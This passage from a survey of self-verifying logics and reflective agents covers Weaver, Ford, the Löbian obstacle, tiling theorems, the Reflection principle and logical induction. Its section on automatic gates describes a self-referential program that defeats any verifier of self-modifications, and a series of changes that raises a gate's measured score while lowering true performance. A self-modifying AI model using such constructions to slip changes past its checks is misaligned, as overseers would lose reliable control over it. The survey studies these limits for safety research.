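Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, □A → A, which he calls "release". In *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, Weaver (2015) argues that the constructive justification for release is circular, even though release looks harmless because anything with a conclusive proof must be true. A constructive proof of □A → A would be a method that turns any proof that A has a proof into a proof of A. The obvious method takes the object p that supposedly proves A and returns it. This works only if p proves A, but we have only a proof that p proves A. Inferring from this proof that p does prove A requires release.

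The logic is intuitionistic for statements about assertibility, which means that one cannot assume "A or not A" for them. Purely arithmetical statements keep this law of excluded middle. Both restrictions matter when a sentence denies its own assertibility. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬□L:

1. L → ¬□L (half of the equivalence)
2. L → □L (capture)
3. ¬L (from 1 and 2, since L implies a contradiction)
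4. □¬L (capture, from line 3)

The argument stops there because the falsity of ¬□L, given by line 3, does not establish □L in intuitionistic logic. With release, □L would imply L, which line 3 rules out. We would then get ¬□L, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. With excluded middle, we could consider two cases. If □L, then both L and ¬L are assertible, and so is 0 = 1. If ¬□L, then L, which contradicts line 3, and anything follows. Either way, the system would prove □(0 = 1). Weaver's 2015 talk describes the remedy as a logical tightrope, on which one avoids proving falsehoods by leaving open the possibility that they are provable.

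Now let S be PA or any extension of it in the same language whose axioms a program can list. S□ is S with the principles for □, induction for formulas that contain □, and a "jump axiom" saying that all the other axioms are assertible. S□ proves that every one of its own theorems is assertible:

1. Every axiom other than the jump axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible too, by capture.
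3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, by the modus ponens principle. (With the generality principle, this also covers the form of modus ponens with "for all" that S□ uses.)
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every derivation is assertible.

PA cannot define truth, so it can't prove the corresponding result about truth. Weaver avoids this obstacle by taking □ as a new basic predicate and assuming less about it than one would about truth.

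The proof that consistency is assertible starts with the two-case argument behind the simple selector in the debate about Artemov's work, which shows that S□ proves that for every n, S□ proves "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in S□". All of S□'s theorems are assertible, so each of these statements is too. The generality principle then makes the statement that no n codes such a derivation assertible, which is □Con(S□). PA has no such principle for ordinary provability.

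Gödel's theorem applies to S□, so S□ does not prove Con(S□) unless it is inconsistent. Weaver's result is about a different sentence. He had earlier studied systems with release as a rule of inference, which lets you infer A once you have derived □A. Adding this rule to S□ would give Con(S□), but that sentence is only about derivations that don't use the rule, so the consistency of the enlarged system would remain unproved.

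Whether □Con(S□) amounts to self-verification depends on what □ means. Weaver holds that proving □A expresses trust in A just as proving A does, and he uses □ to let an agent act on the knowledge that a proof exists. If □ means what he intends, S□ has a single theorem that covers everything it can derive. But the axioms also allow other meanings. Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of S□ if every sentence, including 0 = 1, counts as assertible. On that reading, □Con(S□) is true but uninformative. S□ therefore verifies its consistency only for someone who already understands "assertible" in Weaver's sense and accepts that the axioms are assertible.

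### Ford: logic restricted to settled statements

Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL, restricts the logic of ordinary statements as well. In grounded arithmetic, one may assert a statement only if a computation that finishes supports it. Evaluating "this statement is false" requires first evaluating that same statement, so the computation never finishes, and neither the statement nor its negation is derivable. Logicians call a logic that allows such gaps "paracomplete". In Ford's (2026) *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, an expression counts as true-or-false only once one has proved it true or proved it false.

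In ordinary hypothetical reasoning, someone who assumes A and derives B may conclude A → B. In reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA), a version of the theory, this step can fail if no computation settles A. Curry's paradox uses the step with the sentence "if this statement is true then pigs fly" as A, and Löb's sentence L has much the same structure as Curry's.

Unlike Willard's theories, RGA proves that every two numbers have a sum and a product. It also allows definitions to refer to themselves without restriction. Ford (2026), in *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, proves RGA consistent and checks every result in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. "For all" has an unusual meaning in RGA. "Every number has property F" is true when RGA's own proof search finds a proof of F(x) for an unspecified x, and false when RGA refutes F(n) for some particular n. Some statements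 meet neither condition even though RGA proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. These statements have no truth value in RGA, whereas in PA a general statement in this position, such as Con(PA), still has one.

Gödel's proof repeatedly uses Prov(G), the claim that an unlimited search will succeed, as a hypothesis. RGA cannot prove that its own unlimited searches have yes-or-no answers, so it does not generally allow steps such as the one from line 6 to line 7, which turns "if G is provable, so is 0 = 1" into "if 0 = 1 is not provable, neither is G".

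Ford (2026), in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*, examines the effect of removing this uncertainty. The system, OGA, changes one rule so that a general statement has a definite answer whenever each of its instances does. OGA can then certify that every question about whether a computable function always gives a value has an answer, even if nobody can find it. Gödel's sentence has a truth value in OGA, but OGA can neither prove nor refute it.

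*Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines a truth predicate for RGA's whole language within RGA. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules this out for consistent classical theories with enough arithmetic. The paper also includes a proof checker for RGA written in RGA. Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true according to the truth predicate. But proving separately that each theorem is true is not the same as proving the general statement that all theorems are true.

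According to Artemov, Ford's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (November 2026) extends RGA to a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺, by adding a rule called "adoption" in order to derive a single general sentence of consistency. Artemov sees a resemblance between adoption and a rule that Joseph Shoenfield studied in 1959. Shoenfield's rule lets one conclude that every number has property F when a computable function lists proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. PA with this rule proves Con(PA).

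Artemov's description fits a sentence about either RGA or RGA⁺, and the difference matters a great deal. If the sentence is about RGA, a stronger system has proved a weaker one consistent, as when PA with its reflection principle added proves Con(PA). The result would be self-verification only if the sentence also covered derivations that use the adoption rule. That would be far more surprising, but the usual proof of Gödel's theorem would not rule it out, because that proof relies on logical steps that grounded arithmetic restricts.

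### Should a doubter be persuaded?

A theory's proof of its own consistency is evidence that the theory is consistent only if such a proof would be harder to obtain in an inconsistent theory. The proofs in Willard's theories don't meet this condition, because an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency just as easily. For example, suppose we add to Peano arithmetic (PA) the sentence "no derivation from PA and this sentence ends in 0 = 1". The new theory proves its own consistency in one line, as Willard's theories do, but it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

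The same example counters Artemov's general argument for certificates. He says that trusting a theory's consistency used to require trusting infinitely many derivations, whereas a finite certificate reduces the task to checking one object. But the inconsistent theory's one-line certificate is also finite, and it passes every check. The reason to trust Willard's theories is his outside proof, which helps people who trust ordinary arithmetic but suspect that his self-referential axiom causes trouble.

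Weaver's S□ can prove that its own consistency is assertible even when it also proves that it is inconsistent. Let S be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. S□ then proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible, but the argument above still applies. Weaver excludes such cases with a separate theorem, which says that if the axioms of S are true, then S□ proves no false arithmetical sentence A, nor □A, □□A and so on. Someone who doubts S has no reason to accept that its axioms are true, but someone who trusts S and worries only about the new predicate learns that adding □ introduces no false arithmetical theorems.

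The derivation of the consistency sentence in Ford's system is evidence only to a doubter who already accepts the adoption rule, which goes beyond the system whose consistency was in question. There is a further problem if "for all" keeps its meaning from RGA, because the truth of "no number codes a contradiction" then depends on the results of the system's own proof search. Ford's Isabelle proof is better evidence, though it covers only RGA without the adoption rule. It verifies RGA externally, in a logic much stronger than arithmetic, and should reassure anyone who trusts that logic and finds grounded reasoning unfamiliar.

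## Reflective consistency: agents that rely on their own or a successor's reasoning

The theories discussed so far only prove theorems. An agent also acts on what it proves, and it may have to decide whether to keep reasoning the way it does, or whether to build another agent that reasons the same way.

A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would not choose to replace it after examining it. The corresponding condition for inference is that an agent would keep relying on its own rules after examining them, even for conclusions it has not yet derived.

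An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own decision procedure. An agent can lack this property even if its beliefs don't contradict each other. For example, causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take the opaque box alone. The money is already in place when the agent chooses, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000. But if the agent could rewrite itself before the prediction, causal decision theory would recommend becoming an agent that takes only the opaque box. An agent that values keeping its present rules above everything else will never replace them, so it is reflectively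 consistent even if its beliefs are contradictory.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in similar terms. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

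### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. According to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they chose proofs because independent risks of disaster accumulate when an agent modifies itself many times. If each change carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. A proof carries no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

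Let G be the agent's goal, such as "the reactor never overheats". The agent M reasons in a theory T, and performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. Its proposed successor M' uses the same theory and the same rule. Let b be the sentence "M' performs action b". M can try to approve M' like this:

1. b → Prov(b → G) (from the code of M', which acts only on such proofs)
2. Prov(b → G) → (b → G) (needed to get from the existence of a proof to its conclusion)
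3. b → G (from 1 and 2)

Line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves b → G. M can therefore approve M' by this argument only after checking for itself everything M' might do. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises if M' is M at a later time.

Checking everything in advance would defeat the purpose of building M', which may be faster than M or learn things M does not know. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean principle", which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the original agent cannot predict. M has to rely on general facts about how M' reasons, but Löb's theorem prevents it from using those facts.

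### Weaver's four cases

Weaver's 2013 paper applying his assertibility predicate to agents begins with a smaller problem. A machine M reasons in T and may perform a certain action once it has proved A. In each of four cases, M seems to have good enough grounds to act but no proof of A.

Suppose M builds an assistant that reasons in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows how the assistant works, so it can conclude Prov(A), but it cannot infer A from this. It has to retrieve the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

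M proves that a certain procedure would produce a derivation of A, but the derivation would be far too long to write out. M has again proved Prov(A) but not A, and this time it cannot carry out the check.

Changing M's instructions so that it may act on Prov(A) whenever it may act on A solves both problems. M still cannot prove that provable statements are true, but it no longer needs such a proof in order to act.

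**A statement provable for each number.** Suppose the action requires a proof that A(n) holds for every number n. M has proved ∀n Prov(A(n)), that each instance is provable, but not ∀n A(n). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design T so that whenever it proves the first of these statements, it also proves the second. Weaver shows that no consistent theory can do this if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms:

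1. Let A(n) be "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in T".
2. T proves ∀n Prov(A(n)), by the two-case argument behind the simple selector in the debate about Artemov's work.
3. If T had the desired property, it would also prove ∀n A(n), which is Con(T).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

The additional licence does not help here, because it would require M to prove Prov(∀n A(n)). For this choice of A, that sentence means that T proves its own consistency. It is false if T is consistent, so a sound T does not prove it.

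M may prove the disjunction A ∨ Prov(A) without proving either half. M should act if A is true, and also if A is provable, since provability now permits action, but M does not know which of the two holds. For example, T proves that Gödel's sentence G₀ is equivalent to ¬Prov(G₀). Either G₀ is provable, or it is not and G₀ is therefore true. So T proves G₀ ∨ Prov(G₀), although a sound T proves neither half.

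M cannot safely treat every statement about provability as if it were about truth, as an example from Weaver shows. PA proves "if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable", which is Gödel's second theorem stated inside PA. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Weaver's own solution uses his predicate □, which means "assertible". M reasons in the extended system S□, and if A licenses an action, so does □A. Since S□ proves that all its theorems are assertible, M can infer □A from Prov(A). For the general statement, M infers ∀n □A(n) from ∀n Prov(A(n)), and then □(∀n A(n)) by the generality principle. For the disjunction, M can infer □A from either disjunct, from A by capture and from Prov(A) as before.

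| What M has proved | Can M act if Prov(A) is also a licence? | Can M act if □A is also a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant has proved A | Yes | Yes |
| A derivation of A exists but is too long to write out | Yes | Yes |
| A(n) is provable for each n | No | Yes |
| A is true or A is provable | No | Yes |

The drawback is that M's actions now depend on what S□ proves to be assertible. If M starts from PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence is assertible, and M may take any action that any sentence could license. The rule is safe only if the starting axioms are true, which M cannot establish from within its own system.

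### Successors that act

All four cases concern a single sentence, but to build a successor that acts on its own, M has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. M can prove that M' will take only actions that T proves to lead to G, but this is not the same as proving that "building M' leads to G" is provable. So the additional licence for Prov(A) does not remove the obstacle.

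M could give its successor a weaker theory. Let Tₙ be the theory obtained by adding a reflection principle to PA n times in succession. T₃ proves that everything T₂ proves is true, so an agent that reasons in T₃ can approve one that reasons in T₂. That agent can approve one that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. The sequence ends there, because an agent limited to PA cannot approve another agent limited to PA.

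Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended the line forever by constructing an infinite sequence of consistent theories, all containing PA, each of which proves that the next is sound. But Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories are unsound. Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" shows what can go wrong. Suppose the goal is for some agent in the line to press a button eventually. Each agent searches, up to a fixed length, for a proof in its own theory that the button will get pressed if it leaves the task to its successor. If it finds no such proof, it presses the button itself.

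Each agent can reason that its successor will either press the button or find a proof that someone later will. Because the agent's theory proves that the successor's theory is sound, the agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way. If their proof searches are long enough to find this argument, every agent leaves the task to the next one and nobody ever presses the button, so each agent has proved a false statement.

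A second construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory. In a simplified form, one adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and calls the new theory K. For each formula φ, K has the axiom:

κ > 0 → (Prov(φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1))

Here Prov means provability in K itself. If κ is positive and K proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not lead to a contradiction, because K cannot prove that κ is positive. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true, because they apply only when κ is positive. Everything K proves is therefore true when κ is 0, which makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on.

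Now suppose each agent acts only if K proves that its action keeps the reactor safe from the current step until κ steps later. M wants to build M', which will take over at the next step:

1. If κ is 0, only the current step matters, and M can check that building M' is safe during that step.
2. If κ is positive, M' will act only on a proof in K that the reactor stays safe for κ steps after M' takes over.
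3. By the axiom, the reactor is then safe for at least κ − 1 steps after M' takes over, which is κ steps from now.

M can approve M', and M' can approve its own successor in the same way. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every value of κ and conclude that the reactor will always be safe, but M itself can conclude only that the reactor will be safe for κ steps. M also loses one unit of κ whenever it relies on a proof in K that it has not seen, even if the proof comes from an assistant that only reports theorems. The method works only for certain goals. If M has to get a button pressed within κ steps, it cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it has to press the button immediately, which prevents procrastination but also delegation.

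Weaver offers a related construction that uses an infinite sequence of constants, each greater than the next, to determine how many times over the goal must be assertible. He says the earlier constructions have a "nonstandard flavor" and that this is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

Another approach is to limit what M trusts its successor to do. Fallenstein's note constructs an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for some purposes. If a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves that every step will be safe, and a calculation can check whether each step is safe, then every step will be safe. The same argument made consistency proofs attractive to Hilbert. M can therefore trust a proof that "the reactor never overheats", given a computable model of the reactor, but not a proof that "someone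 will eventually press the button", because a consistent theory can prove that even if it is false.

Logicians had already found sequences like Fallenstein's. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay with answering Gaifman's question of whether a program could generate one. It adds that the known examples generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to find a sequence of natural theories. An agent's designer might therefore have to choose theories because they form such a sequence, rather than because they describe the world well.

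Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent, M', think but not act. M' then becomes a theorem-proving assistant whose reports M can rely on under the extended licence. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The drawback is that every action has to go through the original decision-maker, which may be the slowest part of the system. Soares (2014) restricts the environment instead. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if the environment is a causal graph with a particular structure.

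### Objections to the problem

The 2021 post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions the definition of trust behind the problem, which it attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this definition, X trusts Y if X can formally prove that Y's conclusions will be true. X can then trust only agents whose reasoning is strictly weaker than its own, so no agent can trust itself. This could mean that the definition is wrong. A mathematician who uses PA relies on its rules without first proving them sound, and M relies on T in the same way whenever it acts on a proof. M could also rely on the reasoning of M' without such a proof.

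This is right about accepting reports, and Weaver's additional licence applies it. But M also has to decide whether to build M', and its instructions let it act only if it can prove that the action leads to G. If M' uses the same theory, that proof meets the same obstacle at line 2. A designer could add an instruction that permits M to build any agent that acts only on proofs in T. M would then need no proof, but it could never move to a better theory, and the designer's judgement would have replaced its own. This may be a sensible arrangement, but it avoids the obstacle by having someone outside the system vouch for T.

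Others doubt that practical agents need such proofs. In the discussion below the 2013 announcement, one critic says that modelling a self-improving AI this way is like modelling it as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. The critic suggests that there could be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The reply is that even an unrealistic formal model lets people say exactly what it lacks. The announcement similarly argues that knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is very far from building a chess computer, but that someone who does not know even that is confused about the game.

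Program verification supports the critics to some extent. Engineers routinely prove that a particular program has a particular property by analysing its code, without proving that their own logic is sound. M could do the same for a successor whose design it understands. This becomes harder if M' will design its own successor, and that successor will design another, using methods M does not understand. M then needs a general argument that sound reasoners build only sound reasoners, and it faces the same obstacle as before. So the problem matters for long lines of agents that justify each change by proof. The announcement describes its own model as very far from how a realistic AI would work, and the draft leaves open how agents that reason with probabilities should approve their successors.

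### Agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this observation in what they call mathematical sketches of tiling theorems. Their agents weigh possible outcomes by probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The theorems concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

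Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

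An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, chooses an entire policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Under the fairness assumption, the two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

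The proof is short because it avoids the hard part of the problem, which is relying on a later decision that the agent cannot yet predict. The agent settles every choice in a single calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to choose red too, and it ends up with $5 instead of $10.

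An agent in this position would gain by changing its decision procedure, so the tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that such traps do not arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and cannot force a further self-modification. Let m be a self-modification that forces a certain later action. The argument compares m with an imitation of it that looks the same from outside but changes nothing:

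1. By a fairness assumption, m is worth exactly as much as the imitation would be if the agent took the same later action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action, other than a self-modification, and a later action.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well by choosing the best present action and taking "whichever later action belongs to the best combination", even if it does not yet know which action that is.
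4. The agent is certain that its ordinary decision rule will select that later action, and that it will follow the rule. It can therefore leave the later choice to itself.

So some action that does not modify the agent is worth at least as much as m. The agent knows how it will decide later but not what it will do, which satisfies the Vingean principle at least in form.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in line 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate at line 3 is too low by at most ε for every self-modification, then no self-modification looks better by more than ε. The error does not grow through the rest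 of the argument, but the agent still has to learn to reduce it towards zero.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues hope to handle these by extending logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. They do not yet have a tiling theorem for this extension. Even a complete theorem would not show that the agent reasons well. The agent calculates every expected value from its own beliefs, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy all the assumptions and see no reason to change.

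### Automatic gates for self-modification

Today's self-modifying systems usually rely on tests rather than proofs or their own expectations. A program proposes a change, and an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether such a gate could always be right. They treat an agent as a program that scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A program q is an improvement on p if q scores higher.

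No gate that always halts can accept exactly the improvements. To see why, suppose that V is such a gate, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now build a program q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, and then does the opposite of what V's verdict calls for:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so V has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
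- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, much as Gödel's method produces sentences that refer to themselves. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They also show how to construct the change on which a given gate fails, and they extend the proof to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

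Randomness does not get around the theorem. If a gate tosses coins and errs with probability at most 1/3, a deterministic program can simulate every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict, which would always be correct. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists. A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem because it is no longer a program that always halts.

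A self-modifying agent can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting every change, or avoid missing good ones by accepting every change, but requiring proof is more useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. A program can list every pair of programs (p, q) for which there is a proof that q improves on p, but no program can list every pair for which q does improve on p, because p may score 0 only because it runs forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent would therefore miss infinitely many improvements even if the Löbian obstacle did not exist.

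A gate can find improvements reliably if the score itself has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The gate takes a fixed number of proposals, allows limited time for generating each one, runs each candidate up to the limit, and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. If any of the proposals is an improvement under this score, the gate finds one. The contrary program q is no longer a counterexample, because it has to run the gate before it can answer. The gate runs candidates for the full time limit, so q exceeds the limit and scores 0. Moser and colleagues checked this result in Lean, along with the theorems about gates and searches without limits.

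But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose there are six tasks, and a program earns a point for each task on which it outputs 1. The measured score counts only answers that arrive before the time limit, while the true score counts late ones too. The first program solves every task, but always too late. Each change makes one more task fast and abandons another:

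| Program | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2k tasks, k changes of this kind raise the measured score from 0 to k and halve the true score. Nothing in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate, and the gate evaluates every change correctly by its own measure. The losses occur only on answers that arrive after the time limit, which the gate does not check. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the program that proposes changes adapts to the schedule of these longer checks.

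## Self-trust in degrees: probabilities about one's own beliefs

A proof-based agent must either trust its future proofs completely or check each one. Someone who holds degrees of belief can trust their future judgement without being certain of it. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this kind of self-trust, called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as follows, where Cr₀ stands for a person's degrees of belief ("credences") now and Cr₁ for their credences at some later time:

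Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

The bar means "given that". Someone who learns that they will be 80% confident of A tomorrow should be 80% confident of it today. If they think they are equally likely to end up at 80% or at 40%, they should now be at 60%, the average. When r is 1, the rule resembles the principle Prov(A) → A, because under it people should accept in advance whatever they will later be certain of.

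Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be 80% confident of A tomorrow, but given that she will be, her credence in A is only 50%. A bookmaker makes three bets with her:

1. Today the bookmaker pays Ann 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true. The sale is off if her credence tomorrow is not 80%.
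2. Today the bookmaker bets 15 cents, at even odds, that her credence tomorrow will not be 80%.
3. If her credence tomorrow is 80%, the bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on A for 80 cents.

| Bookmaker's gain | Credence 80%, A true | Credence 80%, A false | Credence not 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | −$0.15 | −$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| Bet 3 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 | 0 |
| Total | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |

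Ann considers each bet fair when she makes it, yet she loses 15 cents whatever happens.

### When the future self is a poor guide

Reflection is a bad rule for people who expect their judgement to get worse. Briggs describes six kinds of counterexample. In one, from David Christensen, a person is certain to take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires this person to be 99% confident of it already. In another, from William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. Reflection requires them to be only 10% confident now that they are eating spaghetti.

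In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace their memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path can see the mountains and will forget nothing, but knows that on arrival they will be only 50% confident of having come that way, because they would have the same memories either way.

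Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics that most of their examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would impair his judgement. He also argued for a more general principle without using Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, says the original rule is about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. But then a reasoner needs some way to know that a change will be favourable.

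Briggs specifies that people should obey Reflection if they are certain that they will learn only truths and will update by conditionalization, which means that after learning E, their credence in A becomes their earlier credence in A given E. With some idealising assumptions, this qualified rule follows from the laws of probability. Briggs concludes that the Dutch book against Ann reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. This seems right, because a bookmaker could also profit from someone about to take LSQ, who would still be right to doubt that they can fly.

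Briggs assumes, as an idealisation, that people are always certain of their own current credences. In *Second Guessing*, Roush rejects this as a general requirement of rationality. For a reasoner that can form sentences about its own probabilities, the assumption leads to a contradiction.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let P(A) be the probability that a reasoner gives to A, and let χ be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half":

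χ ↔ P(χ) < ½

The method that produced Gödel's sentence also produces χ if the reasoner's language has a symbol for P. Suppose the reasoner obeys the laws of probability and knows its own probabilities exactly.

- If P(χ) is below ½, the reasoner is certain that it is. χ is equivalent to that fact, so P(χ) must be 1.
- If P(χ) is ½ or more, the reasoner is certain that χ is false, so P(χ) must be 0.

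Either way, there is a contradiction. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided it by making self-knowledge slightly imprecise. Although no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains, it can contain its own "subjective probability" function. Their principle says that for all fractions a and b:

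if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If the reasoner's probability for φ lies between two fractions, however close together, the reasoner is certain that it does. It need not be certain of the exact value. If P(χ) were 0.49, the reasoner would be certain that P(χ) was between 0.48 and 0.495, and hence below ½, so the contradiction would return. A value of 0.51 would also lead to a contradiction. But at exactly ½ there is no contradiction, because every interval around ½ contains numbers on both sides of it. The reasoner can be certain that P(χ) is between 0.49999 and 0.50001 and still think there is a 50% chance that it is below ½.

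These beliefs are consistent only because of non-standard numbers. If P(χ) is below ½ but above every number in the sequence 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999, and so on, it must be infinitesimally less than ½. The reasoner assigns 50% probability to structures where this is true.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but does not provide a way to compute one. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that such a P must give probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies a reflection principle of this kind, a limit similar to Gödel's second theorem. A weaker principle about expected values avoids this limit in some cases. Logicians have continued to study probabilities for self-referential sentences. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) gives reasons for both worry and cautious hope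 about the related Kaplan–Montague paradox, a slightly stronger version of the liar paradox.

### Logical induction

A coherent reasoner has to be certain of every theorem, however hard it is to prove. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody who has yet to do the calculation meets this standard. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace it with a standard that a computer can meet, based on a market with three parts:

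- A theorem prover for a theory T lists more theorems each day.
- On day n the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price acts as a probability.
- Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that produces its strategy for day n in an amount of time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The number of shares it trades must vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

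The theorems listed by a given day rule out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences, and each remaining way gives a trader's holdings a value on that day. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed loss. The market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

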